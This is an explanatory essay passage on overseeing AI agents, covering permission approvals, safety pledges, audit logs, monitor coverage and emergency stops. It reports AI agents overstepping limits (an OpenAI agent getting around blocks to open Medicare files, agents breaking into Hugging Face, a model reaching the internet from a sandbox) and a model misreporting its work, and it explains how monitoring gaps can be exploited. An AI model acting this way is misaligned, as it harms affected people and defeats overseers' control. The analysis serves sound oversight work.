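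This mostly solves the problem of workload. It helps against the false phone number only if whoever wrote the policy thought of contact details, and against the leak only if the policy stops the agent's reply before the data leaves. It also creates a new way to fail, because even a careful and unhurried approver never sees a harmful request that the policy doesn't select. Some of the judgement that made a human approver attractive therefore goes back into a rule written in advance.

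### How people answer permission requests

Coding agents provide the best evidence on how people use their power to refuse, because an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in one session. Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and by August 2026 its figure was 97 per cent.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests, someone has to insert one they should refuse, without telling them.

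Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

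The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. If the company had used the testers as a second check after the classifier, 110 dangerous commands would still have passed.

One reason for caution is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong click did them no harm, and a developer whose own database is at stake may look harder. Another is that Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its customers get more out of it when they can leave it running. A second comparison, of real sessions, supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode,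 so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is what one would expect from people who get tired of clicking, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with the classifier.

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The user whom the procedure protects must also follow it and may grant exceptions to it. Koch warns that people will bypass a safety measure that makes a system unusable, and this looks like an example.

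However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of them presumably want something different, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that they read a plan, which arrives occasionally and describes a whole piece of work, more carefully than they read the sixtieth request to run a command. An employee with six new payees a day is probably more like the person reading plans.

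Auto mode is close to what Kaptein and colleagues recommend, since a policy determines when a person has to answer. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without a check by the classifier, which judges most other actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. The employee who approves the cleaning firm has no such protection, because the agent wrote the summary she reads.

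The classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases, in Anthropic's earlier tests, in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to clean up some code, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' 13.6 per cent reflects how people behave under a stream of requests, and a reviewer with ten minutes and a telephone might catch more.

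### A rule that its author could rewrite

Unlike an employee who skips an approval that someone else requires, a company can change a rule it made for itself instead of breaking it.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain level of capability, for example in biology that could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises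 AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes RAND's strictest security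 standard as currently not possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop classifiers that block content about chemical and biological weapons. It brought the corresponding safeguards into force in May 2025. But a pledge to pause would have been hardest to keep when Anthropic faced competitors and unhelpful governments, which is also when outsiders most needed the company to keep it.

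Whether Anthropic broke a promise is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an Anthropic employee defending the change in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Both accounts can be true, because the text allowed Anthropic to change its commitments, but people who relied on what employees told them had no reason to expect that it would.

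Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaces hard commitments with public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that senior executives, the board and a separate trust can veto big advances in capability, but calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic has since updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report at least makes such changes visible, so outsiders can ask about them.

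Anthropic still paused after dropping the pledge. On 30 November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was proactive and not prompted by any safety or security incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, while Amodei proposes a general rule of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

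A company that pauses by choice may be just as safe as one that is required to, for as long as it makes that choice. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The November decision doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the news.

### A release check that held

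On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in both areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

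NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off, since the model had improved in other respects, such as giving up less often when a task became hard. A more persistent agent might also be more inclined to overstep its limits, though OpenAI didn't claim that one caused the other. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name.

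So a procedure stopped a launch the company wanted. But outsiders don't know which evaluations were used or what the pass marks were, so they can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or managers looked at mixed results and decided against launching. In the second case, the same managers could decide differently about the next model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote the rule it had to follow and judged its own compliance.

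The two companies also had very different amounts to lose. To keep its pledge, Anthropic might have had to stop until the necessary safeguards became possible, while its competitors carried on. OpenAI gave up one release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before and had more in development. Either company might have acted as the other did if their positions had been reversed, so these two cases don't show that companies will follow release checks but break pledges to pause.

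A release check also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does before release. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but sets an extremely high bar for those it ships to users. An experimental OpenAI model had already gained access to an Australian health system's database, and no decision about its release could have prevented that. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same gap for a single approval, where the harm happens before anyone asks for approval. The company with the invoice agent also has this gap if it tests new versions on its live bank account and applies its release rule only afterwards.

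## Detective safeguards: audit logs and monitoring

If the company tests a new version of the invoice agent on its live bank account and the agent pays a fraudster, a release rule can't help any more. The company then depends on its log, which is useful only if five things happen:

1. Something records the payment.
2. Nobody alters or deletes the record.
3. A person or a program reads it.
4. The reader recognises that the payment is fraudulent.
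5. Someone with the authority to act does so.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 59 per cent of the time.

The first step depends on what the log entry contains. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that prepares insurance contracts. A program finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines in the documents, and the agent summarises them as "one material issue". If the insurer keeps only the summary, nobody can discover later that it was wrong. The paper therefore recommends storing facts, assertions and decisions as separate types of entry. The invoice agent's log should contain the invoice and the bank's confirmation. It can also contain the agent's statement that it verified the supplier, if the entry is marked as the agent's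 claim.

### Three entries in a hash-chained log

A clerk who has helped a fraudster has a reason to edit the log afterwards. A hash-chained log makes such edits visible because each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprint is a short value that a hash function calculates from a text of any length.

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the amount in euros, and keeping the last three digits.

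| Entry | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 310 euros to a paper supplier | 000 | 310 |
| 2 | 4,200 euros to a cleaning firm | 310 | 370 |
| 3 | 95 euros to a courier | 370 | 685 |

Suppose the clerk changes the second payment from 4,200 to 420 euros. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 590, because 7 × 310 + 420 is 2,590. But entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 370, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch.

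The clerk can fix this by writing 590 into entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint to 225 and makes the whole log consistent again. A short script could rewrite even ten thousand later entries in moments. The chain therefore doesn't protect the log from someone who controls all of it, unless an outsider has a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the company's auditor wrote down 685 on the evening of the third payment, a log that produces 225 for the same entry can't be the original.

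The outsider's copy also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of the log. If the clerk deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and only the auditor's 685 shows that there was once a third. However, the copy protects only entries made before it was taken. If the auditor receives a fingerprint every midnight, the clerk can still rewrite each day's entries until midnight.

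The toy formula is easy to defeat, since changing 4,200 to 5,200 leaves the fingerprint at 370. Real logs use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which process the full text of an entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Hashing cannot reveal a payment that was never logged. If the agent pays someone through the old folder from which the bank collects files overnight, the three entries still match, and so does the auditor's copy. The company can find such a payment by comparing the log with its bank statement, because the bank lists every transfer regardless of how the order arrived. Leaked customer data is harder to find this way because no outside party regularly sends the company a record of it.

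McCann argues in *The Two Boundaries* that logs can diverge from the actions they record because they are kept in a separate system. A separate logging program can miss events, or its developers may fail to update it when the main system changes. McCann's boundary writes a hash-linked record as part of carrying out each action, so he concludes that the record and the action can't diverge. This improves on separate logging for actions that pass through the boundary, but the boundary doesn't record actions that bypass it. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such bypasses from their own system's guarantees because "No layer can intervene on what it never sees", and they expect these bypasses never to be discovered.

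### Whether a record can replace prevention

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a suggestion they called "compromise recording", which was to reliably record a loss with a simple mechanism instead of preventing it with elaborate ones. They compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get the papers but can't avoid damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know.

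Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that compromise recording, or reliably recording that a break-in has occurred, would work well in computers. A break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase any record of it. They listed it as one of two principles from physical security that apply only imperfectly to computers, though they later allowed that it "may be a useful strategy".

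Practice has since moved towards recording. Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 principles, writes that event logging and auditing have become essential to every secure system. Tallam treats an AI agent's audit record as a basic part of the architecture rather than a fallback, and cites Saltzer and Schroeder for the idea that a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Saltzer and Schroeder were less favourable to that idea than the citation suggests.

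A hash chain with an outside copy answers much of their objection, because an intruder can no longer rewrite old entries unnoticed. But their best example depends on whether the harm can still be repaired once it is discovered. If an army learns that the enemy has seen its tactical plan, it can make a new one, and the stolen plan becomes worthless. The company can likewise replace a leaked password, but not its customers' home addresses. A record can therefore substitute for prevention only where someone can still repair the harm and learns of it in time to do so.

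A record can also help with prevention. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves an insurance claim for 4,800 dollars, under a rule that claims of 5,000 dollars or more need a senior reviewer. Before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. Their controller keeps an append-only log (it can add entries but not remove them) and records which entries each approval relied on. When the new estimate arrives, the controller treats the old approval as stale, holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect.

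The replay compared the controller with a system designed never to recheck an approval, so the controller was almost certain to do better. The paper presents the results as an illustration of how the design behaves, not as evidence that it works in production. Employees of a vendor, runctrl.ai, co-wrote the paper. Still, the example shows that a log can be useful before harm occurs if a program reads it at the right moment.

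### Locks and police

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, valued records for a different reason. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000), he argues that security outside computing depends on value, locks and punishment. Most houses are easy to break into. Locks keep out casual intruders, but people are protected mainly because the police catch enough burglars to make burglary a poor career. Perfect defences exist, such as safe deposit boxes, but people rarely use them because they are expensive and inconvenient. Lampson concludes that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

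The argument relies on a simple condition. If p is the probability of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain, punishment deters someone when

p × F > G.

Suppose a clerk could make 4,200 euros from one fake supplier, and that losing her job and facing a court would be as bad for her as losing 60,000 euros. She has a reason to stay honest if her chance of being caught is above 7 per cent. If an auditor checks one payment in fifty, her expected penalty is 1,200 euros, which is less than she would gain. Checking one in ten raises it to 6,000 euros, which is more than she would gain. So an auditor can deter her without reading the whole log, as long as the auditor would recognise the fraud and the clerk knows about the checks.

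Audit logs work best as a deterrent for staff, who know the rules, have jobs to lose, and can be found by the company. They work much less well against a fraudster in another country whom no police force is looking for. Lampson makes a similar exception for national security, where avoiding mistakes in the first place matters more because there are no police or courts to punish attackers.

Deterrence is harder to define for the AI agent. *Accountability and Identifiability*, which proposes a formal definition of accountability, defines punishment using traces of events and utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much a party values an outcome. The definition covers automatic punishment and anonymous parties, so it doesn't seem to require a human, but it does require something that punishment can reduce. The invoice agent has no salary, and unless somebody changes it after a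 bad payment, it will treat the next invoice the same way. Developers can penalise a type of behaviour during training, which may make the agent less prone to it, but the entry in the company's log doesn't affect that training unless someone sends it to the developers. Neither an agent misled by a forged invoice nor a clerk who makes an honest mistake is weighing a gain against a risk, although the clerk may check more carefully if she knows that someone will review her work.

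That leaves the company, which may have to pay fines or compensation. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell examined when liability after a harm is a poor substitute for rules that apply before it. Two of the conditions he identified are particularly relevant to AI agents: the harm may exceed what the responsible party can pay, or the victims may be unlikely to sue.

Imagine that the company owns assets worth 2 million euros and a leak of its database would cost its customers 10 million. A 300,000-euro safeguard would reduce the chance of a leak from 10 to 5 per cent. It is worth buying, since it prevents 500,000 euros of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than the 2 million it has, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only 100,000 euros, and it has no financial reason to buy it. A company rich enough to pay all 10 million would be in the same position if it expected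 its customers to sue successfully only one time in five. A rule that requires the safeguard in advance avoids both problems, provided the authorities enforce it.

Detection affects the second condition because customers can't sue over a leak they never hear about. But the company keeps the log, and anything its employees find there may cost it money. Lampson observed that victims keep most computer-security failures secret for fear of embarrassment. A company that fears liability may invest in better safeguards, or it may read its logs less carefully. So rules about who else receives the findings matter as much as the size of the fine.

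Keeping quiet also harms others. In a later version of the paper, Lampson notes that an undetected attack is much more dangerous than an obvious one, because the attacker can repeat it and the victims don't know they should act.

### What 99 per cent coverage means

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann argues that a monitor covering 99 per cent of the ways an agent can act is inadequate, because agents often perform hundreds or thousands of actions in one task. The chance that at least one of n independent actions escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 actions and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the log.

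The arithmetic is right, but the 63 per cent depends on assumptions that may not hold.

A monitor that covers 99 per cent of an agent's pathways does not necessarily see 99 per cent of its actions, because the agent may use some pathways more than others. If the monitor misses one of the agent's hundred tools, it still sees every action as long as the agent never uses that tool, but it misses every email if the agent uses the tool to send them.

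Another assumption is that the monitor's misses are independent. Suppose instead that the agent works in tasks of 20 actions each, and the monitor observes either all of a task or none of it, missing one task in a hundred. On average, one action in a hundred still goes unobserved, but the unobserved actions come in groups of 20. Because 100 actions make up only five tasks, the chance that the monitor misses at least one task is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

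An unobserved action may also be harmless, since most of what the invoice agent does is routine, such as looking up an order number. Suppose the monitor misses 1 per cent of actions, one action in a thousand is harmful, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to escape the monitor. The chance of an unobserved harmful action among 100 is then about 0.1 per cent. On the same assumptions, repeated faults are easier to detect. If a faulty agent makes the same kind of bad payment three times, the chance that the monitor misses all three is one in a million. The company would almost certainly learn that the agent is faulty, though it would still have to deal with the payments.

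Logging 99 per cent of an agent's actions is little evidence of safety if someone is looking for the gap. A fraudster who knows that the company doesn't log the overnight folder will try to get the agent to use it, and the harmful actions are then concentrated in the unlogged 1 per cent.

The same calculation applies to structural limits. If 1 per cent of the agent's payments bypass the payment interface, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent payments will bypass the payee list. A boundary may have gaps that its designer did not intend. Anthropic's test environment, for example, was supposed to have no internet connection. McCann would reply that his boundary has no gap because it covers every action by construction, but that compares a boundary as designed with a monitor as people might really build it. A structural limit does at least block the bad payments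 it covers.

### Twelve certificates in a public log

In 2025 an unusually good log failed to help for a long time because the people it could have warned weren't reading it.

When a phone or laptop connects securely to a service, it checks a certificate that proves the service's identity. A certification authority is supposed to sign the certificate only after confirming that the applicant controls the address. In 2011 attackers used the stolen keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of false certificates. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. The logs let the owner of an address find a false certificate, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

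The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up other addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked nine itself, five within 35 minutes and the other four after weeks, but Cloudflare did not notice any of them.

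Someone posted about the certificates on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, two people reported them to Cloudflare through its channel for security problems, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report*, a message to a public mailing list, that three of the certificates were still valid. This prompted Cloudflare to declare an incident at 12:08 UTC that day, and Fina had revoked the last three certificates by 06:34 the next morning. The problem took less than a day to fix once Cloudflare acted, but the first certificate had appeared more than 18 months earlier.

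The first two steps of the chain had worked, since the log entries existed, were intact and were public. Cloudflare operates one of these logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates. It gives three reasons why it missed the false certificates for its own addresses. The monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare had too many certificates to review by hand and hadn't filtered the alerts well enough. Because the alerts were noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

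The invoice company could easily repeat the mistake about noise. If its log gains 2,000 entries a day and an alert wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, there will be about 100 false alarms a day. With one real fraud every 20 working days, the employee who handles the alerts would see about 2,000 false alarms for each real one, and she is unlikely to still be reading them carefully by the second week. An AI monitor wouldn't become less careful through repetition, but it might make the same errors as the agent it monitors.

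Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Many browsers refuse a certificate that isn't in the public logs, but most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't check. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, those programs would still have accepted them if they trusted Fina. Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome do not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it can't rule out misuse because it can't verify Fina's statement that it kept the private keys in its own systems and destroyed them.

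Making the log public did help in the end, because a stranger caught the problem that Cloudflare had missed. Within a day or so of Zhang's message, others on the mailing list had pointed to more suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for an address that belongs to Oracle. The invoice company can't publish its log because it is full of customers' names and account numbers. It can give an outside auditor access, but that adds only one reader, whereas anyone on the internet can inspect Certificate Transparency logs.

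### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government website. The case shows that a long time can pass even after someone has found the harmful event.

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It opened non-public files in a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

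| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
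| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public | 97 |

Some reports, including Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, date the access to 18 June. The dates differ only because of time zones, as it was still 18 June in Europe and America.

The portal's operators did not notice the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. He also said that the agent had met blocks and found a way around them. A monitor should flag refused requests, but it isn't clear whether the portal failed to record them or recorded them and nobody looked.

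OpenAI had a record of the incident but found it only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Anthropic found its incidents the same way. A government that relies on such reviews depends on a foreign company to search its own files and report what it finds.

OpenAI found the incident within 54 days, then took at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The reason isn't clear from the published dates. It wrote to an address the agency uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message for nearly 36 hours. Jose and Thomas report that Albanese complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

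The known damage seems small. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held aggregated data and no individual medical histories or claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. But more than three months after the access, Albanese still couldn't confirm whether the agent had affected three other health-related government websites. If the files had contained patients' names, those patients would have gone about three months without knowing about the access.

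OpenAI already knew during the last 29 days before the email, so better logging would not have shortened that period. A deadline for telling the victim and a telephone number that somebody answers might have. The invoice company should have both in place in advance, including its bank's fraud desk number and a named employee who must call it as soon as anyone finds a suspicious payment.

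## Escape options: stopping, undoing, leaving and handing over

The employee who calls the fraud desk can save the money only if the bank can still stop the transfer. Her call is an escape option for the company, but other parties may need one too. A cleaning firm whose genuine invoice the agent keeps rejecting needs a way to reach a person. The agent also needs this, for example when the order is for ten chairs and the invoice is for a hundred.

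*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes an architecture for governing AI systems. Under it, staff can interrupt a system or roll it back when it breaches a set limit, people can appeal against its decisions, and the system passes a case to a human when it is too uncertain.

| Who holds the option | What they can do | Example with the invoice agent | How they can end up without it |
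| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | Stop the agent, cancel an action or restore an earlier state | The finance team cancels a transfer during the 24-hour hold | Nobody on duty has the authority to cancel |
| The affected person | Appeal, switch to a human or leave the service | A supplier asks an employee to look at a rejected invoice | The only contact address leads back to the agent |
| The agent | Decline a task or refer it to a person | The agent passes on the invoice for a hundred chairs | Its instructions allow only "pay" and "reject" |

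Who holds the option matters because different parties have different interests. The finance team will hurry to cancel a fraudulent payment, since the company's money is at stake. It has much less reason to hurry over a small supplier's rejected invoice, so the supplier needs an option that doesn't depend on the finance team's goodwill.

### The time available

An escape option works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible,

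with every time counted from the harmful action.

Suppose each payment is held for 24 hours, an employee reads the log once a day, the finance team takes two hours to decide whether a payment is fraudulent, and cancelling it takes another hour. If the agent orders a payment just after the employee has read the log, nobody sees it for 24 hours. The team finishes cancelling it after 27 hours, three hours after the hold has ended. If the employee reads the log every hour, the whole process takes at most four hours.

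Daily reading fails only when a payment waits more than 21 hours to be read, which happens to one payment in eight if the agent spreads its payments evenly over the day. But a fraudster who knows when the employee reads the log can time the invoice so that the payment waits that long.

Office hours also affect how long the hold needs to be. If the employee reads the log hourly but only from nine to five, they will see a payment ordered at 17:05 on Monday at 9:00 on Tuesday, and the team can cancel it by noon, about 19 hours after it was ordered. To catch Friday evening's payments, the company could extend the hold over weekends. It could also let a payment leave only when someone releases it, although genuine suppliers would then have to wait whenever that person is ill.

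The two hours for deciding may be the easiest part to shorten. If cancelling a genuine payment costs the company 20 euros in apologies and paperwork, and failing to cancel a fraudulent one costs 4,200 euros, cancelling is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about half a per cent. The team should therefore cancel a suspicious payment at once and investigate afterwards.

Cancelling an email after it has been sent does not recover leaked data, so the company can only delay the email to give someone time to stop it. If it holds outgoing messages for ten minutes and a monitor raises an alarm within one, someone has at least nine minutes to decide and act. The delay may be tolerable for messages with attachments, but it would annoy a customer waiting for a quick answer.

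### Stopping an agent halfway

The operator's simplest option is a stop button, but it has to work even when the system it controls has wrong information about the situation. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) describes an Airbus that landed in a rainstorm. The pilot pulled the lever for the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, but the computer kept them off because its sensors didn't register that the plane was on the ground. The plane ran off the runway and two people died. Engineers had built in that limit because reversers that engage in the air make a plane fall, but it also disabled the pilot's escape option.

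The invoice company can send its agent a "stop" message, but this works only if the agent reads and obeys it. The company can instead withdraw the payment interface's access to the bank, which works regardless of what the agent does.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause a new problem. For example, an agent that pays invoices may order a transfer and then mark the invoice as paid. If an employee stops it between the two steps, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent may pay it again when it restarts.

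Database engineers prevent this with transactions, which are groups of steps in which either every step takes effect or none does. As Lampson explains, the system first writes down everything it needs to complete the group, then writes a record that commits it to doing so. After a crash, it completes the committed groups and discards the others. But transactions work poorly between organisations, because each would have to lock some of its records while waiting for the other. Few organisations, and certainly not the company's bank, will give up that much control. So after every emergency stop, someone has to compare the unpaid invoices with the bank statement before restarting the agent.

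### Undoing the damage

Lampson ranked detection and recovery above prevention in 2000 and later went further. *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013) calls access control a failure and argues that the financial system is secure mainly because people can undo almost any transaction. Lampson proposes punishing offenders, selectively undoing the damage that malicious software does to data, and requiring online services to respect people's ownership of their personal data. He would keep access control, but with fewer and coarser rules. In his slides *Perspectives on Security* (Lampson, 2015), he says access control fails because people loosen it, usually too much, when it stops them from doing their work, and nobody notices until there is a disaster.

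Selective undoing relies on keeping a log of changes as well as the current data. Suppose the company copies its supplier records every Sunday at midnight, and the log then gains three entries:

1. On Monday at 10:00, the agent misreads an email and changes a cleaning firm's agreed monthly fee from 420 to 4,200 euros.
2. On Monday at 11:00, a clerk corrects the firm's address.
3. On Tuesday, the agent pays the firm 4,200 euros.

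Restoring Sunday's copy would correct the fee but lose the new address. If the company then repeats the logged changes except entry 1, it gets the correct fee and the new address. The log still contains entry 1, so an auditor can see what happened.

The payment is harder to reverse because the money is now in the cleaning firm's account. Lampson suggests a compensating transaction for such cases, a new action that makes up for the old one. The company could ask for 3,780 euros back or treat the next nine monthly bills as paid. Such solutions are necessarily ad hoc, he says, and this one works only because the firm is honest and still in business. He also warns that code for running a log backwards tends to have more bugs, because nobody uses it in normal operation. The company should practise restoring its records before it needs to.

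Lampson writes that anyone who can't undo an action, "such as a wire to Russia", must be much more careful in allowing it. This is a useful rule for deciding which actions need approval. The agent can change a supplier's address without asking, because a clerk can change it back, but a foreign transfer or an email containing customer data should need permission.

The financial system is a poor model for protecting secrets, because restoring the company's records doesn't erase a stranger's copy of the customer list. Lampson's proposal about ownership of personal data might help when the recipient is a known company that a court can order to delete the list, but it won't help against an anonymous thief.

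### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its own research, which shows how an operator uses this option when stopping is expensive.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for the pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk policy.

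Other work stopped for longer or not at all. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed those runs one by one. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Many runs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

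OpenAI also set a deadline for deciding whether to pause. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. If the alert indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is the right default when a pause would do less harm than the activity might. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

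Fortune (2026) described the pause after an unresolved alert as automatic, whereas OpenAI's own text leaves it to the teams. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had built a system that automatically ends a task and alerts a human when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. An automatic stop doesn't require a person to decide, but it interrupts more work.

This difference mattered on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot service from an environment that should have had no access to the live internet. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether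 it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

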